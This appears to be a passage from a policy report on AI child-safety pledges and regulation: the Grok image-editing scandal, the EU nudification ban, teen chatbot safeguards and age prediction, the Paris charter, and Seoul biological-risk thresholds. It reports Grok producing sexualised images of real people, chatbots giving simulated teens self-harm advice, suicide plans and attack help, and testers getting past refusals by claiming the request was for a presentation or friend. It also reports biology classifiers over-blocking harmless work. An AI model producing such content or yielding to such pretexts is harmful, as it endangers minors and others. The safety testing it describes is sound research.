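In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot made by X's parent company xAI, would edit photographs of real people. They replied to pictures of women and girls by telling Grok to put the subjects in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.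 Not all of these would legally count as CSAM, since many showed people in swimwear or underwear. But the IWF found criminal images of girls on a dark-web forum whose users said they had made them with Grok.

A company that kept the Safety by Design principles would have assessed the editing feature before release and blocked such requests, but xAI had not promised to do either. It had signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, but those concern severe risks such as biological weapons. The signatories of the child-safety principles could not make xAI follow them, and Thorn could not publish a gap analysis of a company outside the scheme.

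Public authorities had more leverage. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January 2026, and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. X first limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. In mid-January it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Later that month, the European Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. X faced public outrage as well as legal pressure, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

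Signing might not have been enough either. Meta had promised to remove nudifying services from its platforms, but the company behind one such app, CrushAI, repeatedly got advertisements past Meta's review, and Meta sued it in June 2025. Meta told Thorn that operators set up new web addresses when it blocks the old ones. Still, critics could hold Meta to its promise, and xAI had made no such promise.

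### The EU ban on nudification apps

The Grok affair strengthened the case in Europe for a rule binding every company. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, led the work on a ban on nudification apps as part of a wider amendment to the AI Act, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)).

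*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the two new prohibitions. The first covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate or alter CSAM. Both apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

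General-purpose image models can remain on sale only with adequate technical safeguards. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Providers therefore now have a legal duty close to what the Safety by Design signatories promised at deployment, and it applies to xAI and Midjourney as well as Google. "Adequate" is still open to interpretation, as "appropriate" was in the pledges, but a regulator or court can now decide what it means.

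The wording may also not cover some of the images Grok generated. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini does not obviously show her intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and a similar picture of a child may not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

The EU's ban on AI nudification will be hardest to enforce against small operators that hide their identity. They were never likely to sign a pledge and may have no assets in Europe from which to collect a fine. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

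## Pledges on teenagers' use of chatbots and the Paris children's charter

Pledges on teenagers' use of chatbots deal mostly with who may use a product and how it should behave with young users. This is because a chatbot can harm a teenager gradually, through months of replies that may each look harmless, whereas a fake nude picture of a child is harmful as soon as a model generates it. A filter that checks one message at a time can easily miss gradual harm.

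Two deaths in the United States did much to prompt these pledges. Sewell Setzer, 14, and Adam Raine, 16, killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots, Setzer with a character on the companion site Character.AI and Raine with ChatGPT. Their families sued. No court has ruled on the allegations, according to *Enfants et IA* (2026), an article from Le Courrier de France, a news site written entirely by AI. Character.AI and Google settled the Setzer case and others in January 2026 without any finding of liability. OpenAI contests the Raine case, arguing among other things that Raine should not have used ChatGPT without his parents' consent.

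### What companies promised on their own

On 26 August 2025, the day Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A month later it launched parental controls for ChatGPT. Once a parent and a teenager aged 13 or over link their accounts, the teenager's account has stricter limits on graphic content, sexual or violent role-play, viral challenges and extreme beauty ideals. Only the parent can relax these limits. Parents can also block ChatGPT at certain hours, switch off voice, memory or image generation, and keep the teenager's conversations out of model training. They cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its systems and a human reviewer detect signs of possible self-harm.

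These controls help only families that set them up, and a teenager can unlink the accounts, although OpenAI then notifies the parent. OpenAI's Teen Safety Blueprint of November 2025 was meant to protect teenagers in other families too. It proposed that AI companies estimate users' ages and apply teen rules when in doubt. OpenAI addressed the blueprint to lawmakers as well as the industry, so it was partly a pledge and partly a proposal for regulation.

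In December 2025 OpenAI added rules for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Under these rules, models should put a teenager's safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, such as giving users as much freedom as possible. They should encourage teenagers to seek help from people they trust and treat them neither as small children nor as adults. They should take particular care with self-harm, romantic role-play, drugs, dangerous stunts, eating disorders and requests to hide risky behaviour from parents. A model may still fail to follow these rules.

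Meta changed its rules several times within six months. In August 2025 Reuters reported that the company's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed those passages and said it was training its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with them. In October it announced that parents would be able to block its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant.

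Character.AI gave up more when it announced in late October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Such chats were its main product, so the promise had an obvious commercial cost. Anyone with a teenage account could check whether the company had kept it.

Anthropic does not allow anyone under 18 to use its Claude app. In December 2025 it said that it flags conversations in which users say they are minors, reviews them and closes the accounts it confirms belong to minors. Other companies may build products for minors on Claude if they add safeguards. A 15-year-old who lies about their age and says nothing in conversation that reveals it still gets a product designed for adults.

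These companies need no one's agreement to make or withdraw their promises. Meta's changes mostly increased protection, but the company could reverse them just as quickly.

### How age prediction works

Most of these rules work only if the company knows which users are minors. Users can easily fake a birth date at sign-up, and demanding an identity document from everyone would be intrusive. Age prediction is a compromise in which a company trains a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to recognise patterns that distinguish minors' accounts from adults'. The classifier gives each account a score, and the company treats the user as a minor if the score is above a threshold it has chosen.

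In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is a minor. The signals OpenAI listed include how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage over time and the age the user gave. If the system mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult can regain full access by submitting a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company.

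No age classifier can be right every time, and reducing one type of error usually increases the other. Suppose a chatbot has one million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. At the first setting, the classifier misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors. If the company then lowers the score needed to flag an account, the classifier misses 5% of the minors but wrongly flags 15% of the adults. These rates are assumptions, although the 12% has some basis in a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system had at one point mistaken about that share of minors for adults.

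| | First setting | More cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minors who get the teen version | 88,000 | 95,000 |
| Minors treated as adults | 12,000 | 5,000 |
| Adults treated as minors | 45,000 | 135,000 |
| Adults' share of all accounts on the teen version | 34% | 59% |

By changing the setting, the company protects 7,000 more minors but restricts 90,000 more adults, about 13 for each additional minor. The minors it still misses may get sexual content or role-play that the company itself considers unsuitable for them. Adults flagged by mistake lose features unless they send a face scan or passport to another company. Some have no valid document, and others have good reasons not to link their identity to conversations about their health or sexuality.

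The results also depend on how many minors use the service. If only 20,000 of the million users were under 18, the first setting would flag 17,600 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to adults. A company such as Anthropic, which closes minors' accounts, therefore has a strong reason to have a person review each flagged account before closing it.

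OpenAI applies its teen rules when a user's age is in doubt, which favours caution. But it published neither error rate when it launched the system, so outsiders could not tell how cautious the system was. An overall accuracy figure would not have helped much, because in the example a system that treated every user as an adult would be 90% accurate and protect nobody. A law that adopted the age-prediction pledge would need to require developers to publish both error rates, preferably broken down by age, since a 17-year-old is much harder to tell from an adult than a 13-year-old is.

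### From the G7 to the Paris Peace Forum

While companies were writing their own rules, France used its 2026 G7 presidency to seek common rules. The G7's appeal to AI executives in June 2026 was the forerunner of the Paris charter. In its text on minors from the Evian summit, the G7 (2026) raised concerns about compulsive and habit-forming behaviour and called for services that give parents and minors more control, with protective default settings and parental controls.

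The group's digital ministers also agreed on their first common principles for protecting children online, which cover AI chatbots. According to Digital Watch's *G7 agrees on the first common principles on protecting children online*, the ministers want companies to build in safety from the start and check ages effectively, and they called for better access to data for research on children's well-being. In the French version, published by the Direction générale des Entreprises, a department of the French economy ministry, the ministers express concern about features designed to capture attention and maximise engagement.

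These were requests from governments, which companies could welcome without promising anything. On 12 June the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and charities, scheduled an event on turning research and young people's views into "concrete commitments and design standards for AI models" (Paris Peace Forum, 2026).

In July, France, Spain and Kenya chaired the launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI in Geneva. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) reports 18 member states and several UN agencies, including UNICEF. The Paris charter was published under the coalition's name.

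Campaigners wanted more than a charter, and just before the Geneva meeting 100 organisations called for mandatory safety testing of AI that children use. 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children* lists precertification as the first measure, under which companies would have to show that a system affecting children is safe before they sell it. The groups also asked for meaningful penalties and a ban on manipulative designs that encourage dependency. Precertification would reverse the usual order in the cases against chatbot companies, where families or regulators have to prove harm after a product has reached millions of people.

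### What the charter contains

Companies signed the Charter of Engagement for Safer AI for Children at the Paris Peace Forum on 10 November 2026. The text published by the Élysée, the French president's office, has a preamble, common principles and a joint commitment to independent research. One annex covers how the research programme is organised, and another covers evaluation methods and how results are communicated.

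Under the charter's common principles, AI should be safe and appropriate to a child's age, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. Companies are to test before release "lorsque cela est pertinent" (where relevant), as quoted by Le Courrier de France. These principles are general enough to fit every company described above. Character.AI can say that closing its chats to minors is age-appropriate, and OpenAI can say the same of keeping its own chats open to them with restrictions. This makes the charter easy to sign, but a regulator would have to decide what a 13-year-old's chatbot may do before using "age-appropriate" as a minimum standard.

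The research commitment is more specific. OpenAI says that under the charter, research teams keep control of their conclusions and the findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. Both safeguards address a known problem with industry-funded research. A sponsor that can edit or withhold results may publish only the favourable ones, which distorts the overall picture even if every published study is honest. Outsiders can check the promise to publish by comparing the list of funded projects with the published results.

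Researchers need good data as well as control over their conclusions. A researcher with an ordinary account can measure how often a chatbot gives a bad answer, but not how many teenagers receive one or what they do next. Finding that out requires company records or the cooperation of families, and both raise privacy problems. Companies can also influence a field by choosing which questions to fund, even if they don't interfere with the findings.

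OpenAI committed $2 million to the coalition's scientific research network to support tools for measuring the risks and benefits of AI for children. Researchers may later use these tools on OpenAI's own products. The OpenAI Foundation also supports Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute in the United States, and OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* calls for an international institute on youth AI safety that could build on it. Joint funding by many companies and governments would make such bodies less dependent on any one developer.

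OpenAI confirmed on 12 November that it had signed the charter. Signing another of that week's documents does not show that a company or government accepted the charter. The Paris Peace Forum's *Children First Declaration* (2026), launched on 10 November, the day companies signed the charter, is mostly about investment in children's health, nutrition and education, and mentions digital environments among many other subjects. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported that dozens of countries had signed a declaration at the forum, but a government's signature does not commit the chatbot companies in its territory. The charter does not bind developers that did not sign it, even if many teenagers use their products.

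### Macron's promise of certification

The day before the signing, President Macron announced that companies would accept a "pre-audit" and a "pre-certification", in which models would be studied before they reached children. In an interview with the newspaper Les Echos, reported by Journal du Net, he said that AI should not be a "Wild West". The checks he described were close to those the 100 organisations had demanded in July.

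The charter no longer includes outside certification. Le Courrier de France found that the word "certification" does not appear in the text and that companies do their own testing before release. OpenAI's account of the charter does not mention certification either. The change affects both who does the testing and when. Certification needs a standard that a product can fail, a body independent of the developer to apply it, and a consequence for failing. Under the charter, the developer applies its own test and decides whether a test is relevant.

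"Where relevant" could be a sensible limit if it exempted only tools that no child will use, such as software for reading medical scans. But a company could argue that tests with children in mind are irrelevant because its chatbot is for adults, even if many teenagers use it. A clearer rule would require testing for any product that minors are likely to use, and would make companies publish their reasons whenever they skipped it. The Paris declaration on AI safety, signed the day before, has the same weakness, since it promises outside evaluation "where appropriate".

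The research programme cannot replace certification. Its researchers may find that a product harms teenagers, and bad publicity may then force a change, but the charter is voluntary and gives researchers no power to stop a release. Good studies of children's development also take much longer than the few months between new models.

Companies have practical objections to certification, but most are about how to design a scheme. Companies update chatbots often, so a certificate could be out of date within weeks, and a slow process could delay updates, including safety improvements. No country has an agreed test of whether a chatbot is safe for a 14-year-old. A scheme could, for example, cover the safeguards and the company's testing procedures, and require a new check only after major changes.

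OpenAI has also supported stronger duties in California, where it joined Common Sense Media in January 2026 to propose a ballot measure called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that the measure would require companies to identify young users, block emotional manipulation and undergo independent safety audits every year, with enforcement by the state's attorney general. These audits would not certify products before release, but OpenAI's support for them makes it hard to argue that the industry as a whole finds outside checks unacceptable.

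### The evidence behind the charter

A report delivered to the Élysée at the time of the charter argued for action. According to Le Courrier de France, it found that one in four people aged 12 to 17 uses generative AI every day, and that nearly half of young people in France discuss personal matters with it. It also noted that the technology benefits isolated people and disabled pupils, and that a general ban would hurt them.

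The report cites a study in which 11 models agreed with users far more often than people did, even when users described doing something harmful. Users wanted to return to the chatbots that had agreed with them. If teenagers respond the same way, companies will lose some engagement by making chatbots more willing to contradict them, so a promise to do this is harder to keep than a promise to add a settings page.

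Some of the most alarming figures were based on weak evidence. The Élysée's website said that using chatbots might reduce cognitive faculties by around 55%. The study it drew on measured electrical signals in the brains of 54 adults in Boston while they wrote essays for 20 minutes. Two of the groups differed by up to 55% in how information passed between brain regions, and the researchers rejected the word "damage". Another figure, that 10.6% of French pupils were dependent on AI, represents 11 of the 107 young people in a survey.

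Errors like these support the charter's emphasis on better measurement and are a reason not to write such thresholds into law yet, but they do not show that chatbots are safe for teenagers. Legislators can still require companies to respond properly to suicidal teenagers without knowing what share of pupils is dependent on AI.

### Tests of the safeguards

The best-known test came before most of the companies' promises. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published a test of ChatGPT that used accounts registered to invented 13-year-olds. ChatGPT gave one of them advice on self-harm within two minutes and produced a suicide plan after 65 minutes. It refused some requests, but the testers often got around a refusal by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. CCDH then repeated its 60 prompts to collect 1,200 responses and classed 53% of them as harmful.

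CCDH chose prompts meant to expose failures, so the 53% figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful answer. Outside researchers had not reviewed the test. But a teenager in a crisis may well ask such questions, and the published conversations show that such failures were possible.

In October 2025 CCDH sent 120 prompts on suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to two OpenAI models. It judged 53% of GPT-5's responses harmful, compared with 43% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI objected that the group had used its interface for software developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections. The objection is fair if the figures are used to measure ChatGPT, but many other products run on the same models through that interface. A pledge that covers only a company's own app does not cover those products, or toys that use its models. In a separate test, some AI toys for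 children told testers where to find knives and talked about sex.

Two other groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI shortly before it closed its open-ended chats to minors. Adult researchers used accounts registered to children and talked to 50 characters for 50 hours in total. They counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes, including many they classed as grooming or sexual exploitation. The groups were campaigning for stricter rules and used their own definition of harm, but the count was high enough that moderate changes to that definition would not have made the product look safe.

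Soon after OpenAI launched parental controls, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account on the same computer. Age prediction could help to prevent this, but a new account has little behaviour to analyse.

Problems in long conversations are harder to fix. In November 2025 Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab published tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental health support for teenagers. The chatbots often responded well to a single explicit message about suicide or self-harm. They did worse in longer, more realistic conversations, where signs of illness appeared gradually and the chatbots missed them or changed the subject. The testers concluded that teenagers should not rely on any of the four for mental health support. The results match the weakness OpenAI had acknowledged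 in August and suggest that a certification test of single questions would pass products that fail in longer conversations.

CCDH and CNN published a study in March 2026 in which researchers posing as teenage boys asked ten chatbots for help planning violent attacks. Eight typically gave some help, and only Claude reliably discouraged the attacks. Anthropic also has the strictest age rule, barring minors from Claude entirely, but good general safeguards still protect minors whom an age check misses.

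Academic benchmarks cover more models under more uniform conditions. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) tests whether models refuse unsuitable requests from children. It tested six models with different system prompts, which are a product developer's standing instructions, and found large differences in how well the models protected children. *SproutBench* (2025) contains 1,283 prompts designed around stages of child development, covering risks such as emotional dependency and loss of privacy. Across 47 models, the more interactive ones tended to be less age-appropriate. This correlation is consistent with the concern that engagement and protection conflict, but it does not prove that making a chatbot more interactive makes it less safe.

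These benchmarks test models without the parental controls, alerts and age checks of a finished product. Tests using accounts registered to a 13-year-old include the product's teen rules, but they bypass age prediction because the company already has the user's age. To test the complete system, researchers would need accounts registered to adults but used as real teenagers would use them over several weeks. Companies could do this far more easily with their own data and let an auditor check the results.

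Most of the product tests also date from 2025, before OpenAI introduced age prediction and Meta suspended its characters for teenagers. These tests show why companies needed to act, but they don't cover the newer measures. Repeating the same conversations after each major change would give much better evidence of how well those measures work.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

American states are suing OpenAI over what it said about its safeguards. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen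 private suits over alleged harms.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Its protections may well be better than its competitors', but that would not rebut the allegation of deception, because the product could still be less safe than OpenAI told parents.

The dates of OpenAI's promises will matter in the states' cases. A failure in early 2025 cannot show that the parental controls launched that September do not work, but it may show that earlier assurances were misleading. OpenAI can cite the later measures as evidence of care, and the states can compare each new promise with how ChatGPT behaved afterward. If the cases go forward, the states can also demand internal test results and error rates that none of OpenAI's voluntary pledges has required it to publish.

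## The Seoul commitments and company thresholds for biological misuse

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set in advance the level of risk at which they would withhold a model. The White House signatories of 2023 had agreed to test for biological risks, but not to act on a bad result. The companies set thresholds in advance because biological misuse needs to be prevented before it causes harm, whereas state attorneys general can compare OpenAI's statements about teenagers' safety with harm that has already happened.

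### What the companies signed

Britain and South Korea, the co-hosts of the Seoul summit, announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The UK government stressed that the list included companies from China and the Middle East, which the White House pledge had not. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia signed later.

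AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which sets out three outcomes:

1. Companies identify, assess and manage severe risks. They assess models before release, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they will stay below them.
2. Companies are accountable for doing so, and assign staff, responsibilities and enough resources to the work.
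3. Companies are open about their approach, and explain what part outsiders play in it, if any.

Each signatory also had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The strictest promise, in the text's fourth paragraph, is that "in the extreme" companies will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds.

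The Seoul commitments went further than any earlier pledge, but they let each company set its own thresholds. The company should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and its thresholds should be clear enough to tell whether a model has crossed them. It can withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. It can also change its approach if it announces the change and explains why.

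The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company slightly behind the leaders could argue that none of its models qualify, even if they can help someone make a weapon.

### Who published a framework

Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic published theirs before 2025, and most of the others did so in the days before the Paris summit. xAI published only a draft by the deadline and promised to replace it within three months. It missed that second deadline and published the final version in August 2025.

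According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published no framework by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. METR's list had contained the same names in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Mistral AI and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had no framework in the summer of 2026.

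The commitments also required more than publishing a document. The Midas Project (2025), the group that later noticed the changes to Anthropic's website, found nine days after the deadline that most of the 16 original signatories had not fully met them. It named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, though Meta and xAI had published something.

The frameworks also differ in how much of the Seoul text they include. In METR's December 2025 comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Only six did both, as the Seoul promise requires: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Every framework except Cohere's covered biological weapons in some form.

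### How a threshold pledge works

In a threshold pledge, a developer promises to take a specified action if a model reaches a specified capability. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a good example because the company published its reasoning.

1. **Define the threshold.** Anthropic's threshold at the time was a model's ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. The wider category is known as CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.
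2. **Test for uplift.** Companies begin with quick tests of a model's knowledge. If it does well, they may run a trial in which one group of people has only the internet and another also has the model, usually with its refusals removed. In Anthropic's trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts gave the plans of the internet group an average of 25% and those of the Claude Opus 4 group 63%.
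3. **Compare the result with the threshold.** The second group scored about 2.5 times as high. Each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could plausibly have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6. The threshold also contains no number, which left Anthropic's staff to decide whether this was significant help. They concluded that they could not rule it out.
4. **Apply safeguards.** Anthropic turned on a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.
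5. **Decide on release.** With the safeguards in place, the company judged the remaining risk acceptable and released the model. Had it judged otherwise, its policy would have required it to wait.

Anthropic had described its plan for the safeguards in October 2024. Access controls would determine who could use the model with fewer restrictions. Classifiers would scan each prompt and score each answer as the model wrote it, so that they could stop an answer partway through. A slower system would review conversations afterwards, and staff would look for and block new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

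The same company carries out all five steps and has the most discretion in the third. A developer that wants to release a model can call an ambiguous result reassuring, and outsiders will rarely have enough data to disagree.

### Three companies' thresholds compared

The table lists the biological thresholds of three developers. Anthropic's come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026. Those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are as METR recorded them in December 2025.

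| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might get help | People with a basic technical background | Novices with a basic relevant background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What they might do | Make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Create known biological or chemical threats | Cause additional harm on a severe scale with CBRN weapons |
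| Higher threshold | The model could replace a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team developing a novel weapon | An expert could develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model could complete the whole process without people | None |
| Main evidence | An overall argument based on tests and other information | Tests meant to bring out the model's full abilities | Expected harm in reference scenarios |

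All three companies worry about people who could not make a weapon without help, but Anthropic and OpenAI define these people by education, while Google DeepMind defines them by resources. A wealthy group with no scientists would clearly fit Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions but might not fit Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's higher threshold describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, while OpenAI's wording could apply to one expert working alone.

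The companies' thresholds also measure different things. Suppose a model makes it much easier for a novice to produce a known agent that could kill a few people. The model could meet OpenAI's "High" threshold, which concerns the creation of known threats. It might not meet Anthropic's, which requires the potential for catastrophe, or Google DeepMind's, which depends on expected harm. Expected harm combines the chance of an attack with its likely damage, so Google DeepMind must also estimate how many people would attempt an attack, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

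Unlike OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic specifies a baseline for comparison only at its higher threshold, where it uses the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline, such as this one or the 2021 tools that OpenAI uses, keeps the standard from loosening over time. If each company compared its new model with last year's, every model could appear to add only a little help for an attacker while the total kept growing.

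None of the three gives a number. A law could adopt the shared idea of meaningful help to novices, but a regulator would still have to decide how large an effect counts and who may measure it.

### The first activations

Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, as a precaution. On 17 July, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate software, as "High" in biological and chemical capability, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating in August. That month, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level, which the company sets below the threshold itself.

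These decisions are the best evidence that threshold pledges can change what companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards before they were sure they needed them, and Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with pushing it to develop its classifiers. But Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard just before it had to meet it. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it dropped the requirement to protect a model's weights from sophisticated insiders. It argued, plausibly, that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft was.

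By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly. Anthropic said it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but that these tests could not show that the risk was high either.

Anthropic rewrote its higher threshold in May 2026. The 2025 version covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example by speeding up existing work. The current version covers models that a team could use in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, from design to use. Anthropic said the new threshold better matched the threat of concern, but it also looks harder to reach than the old one.

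Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with biology safeguards that blocked a good deal of harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The trade-off is the same as in age prediction. If nearly all the removed blocks affected students and ordinary researchers, the change reduced safety only slightly. Outsiders could judge this only if they knew how many dangerous requests the classifiers missed before and after the change.

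Anthropic has since reported two signs that its safeguards work. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company said in September it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic can close an account without proving what the user intended, so the number of blocked accounts is not a count of would-be attackers. In October the company announced that, by its own assessment, it had met a goal it had set for itself, which was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system, which the company compared with bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

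### What uplift studies have found

In the largest published laboratory trial, access to AI models had little effect on novices' performance. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit research group, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. They spent up to eight weeks on harmless tasks that required some of the practical skills an attacker would need. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core series of tasks, which is not a meaningful difference.

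The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The pooled results suggest that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but is compatible with a moderate one.

A study by Scale AI, SecureBio and others, published in early 2026, tested knowledge and planning on a computer instead. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

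The two results are compatible because a model can explain a procedure well to someone who still lacks the manual skill to carry it out. The laboratory trial suggests that this lack of skill protected the public in 2025, so written tests alone would exaggerate the danger. But a trial that counts only complete success can miss progress on individual steps, which matters if a determined attacker has more time than a volunteer.

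Both studies also became outdated quickly. Anthropic supported its own extensive laboratory trial and called the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that none of nine leading companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the index assessed. Companies therefore rely mostly on automated tests, expert judgement and trials of older models to decide whether their newest models cross a threshold.

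### Shared guidance and biological tools

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all three companies in the table, has tried to make this work more uniform. The Forum's *Publications* lists a May 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds and others on how to classify biological tests and safeguards. Shared terms make frameworks easier to compare, but the briefs are not binding, and members have kept their own thresholds.

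In July 2026 the Forum published a brief on AI agents and biological tools, which it described as preliminary. Scientists use specialised AI models to predict or design biological molecules, and people have usually needed training to operate these models. An agent that can choose such a tool, run it and interpret the output might let a novice use it. A company that tests its chatbot by asking it questions would not detect this danger, because it comes from combining the agent with the tool.

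Existing frameworks only partly address the problem. OpenAI's higher threshold includes a model that could complete the whole process without human help when connected to equipment. G42's framework mentions biological design tools and says there has been less research on evaluating their risks. A frontier developer also has little control over tools that universities and small companies publish, since the Seoul commitments cover only general-purpose models.

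### Anthropic gives up its pause commitment

In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped this language in version 3.0 of the policy. It now separated the safeguards it would maintain regardless of what its competitors did from those it recommended to the whole industry but would not promise to adopt alone.

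Anthropic mainly argued that the total risk depends on every developer. If it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade others to act, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company could not meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

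Another reason, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that the old policy gave a company an incentive not to declare that its model had crossed a high threshold. After declaring this, the company would have had to adopt very costly safeguards or stop work.

For biological weapons, the practical effect so far is limited. Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever other companies do. But if a model could help develop novel weapons, it promises only to apply protections of about that strength to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers. Its recommendations for the industry go further. Anthropic says making such a model safe would likely require defences that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat, and security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. So by its own account, it might release a model with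 less protection than it thinks the danger requires.

In the policy, Anthropic does promise to delay in two cases. If it has a clear lead, or if all its main competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own measures are good enough. But both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model whose only danger was biological misuse would not trigger them. Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to the company.

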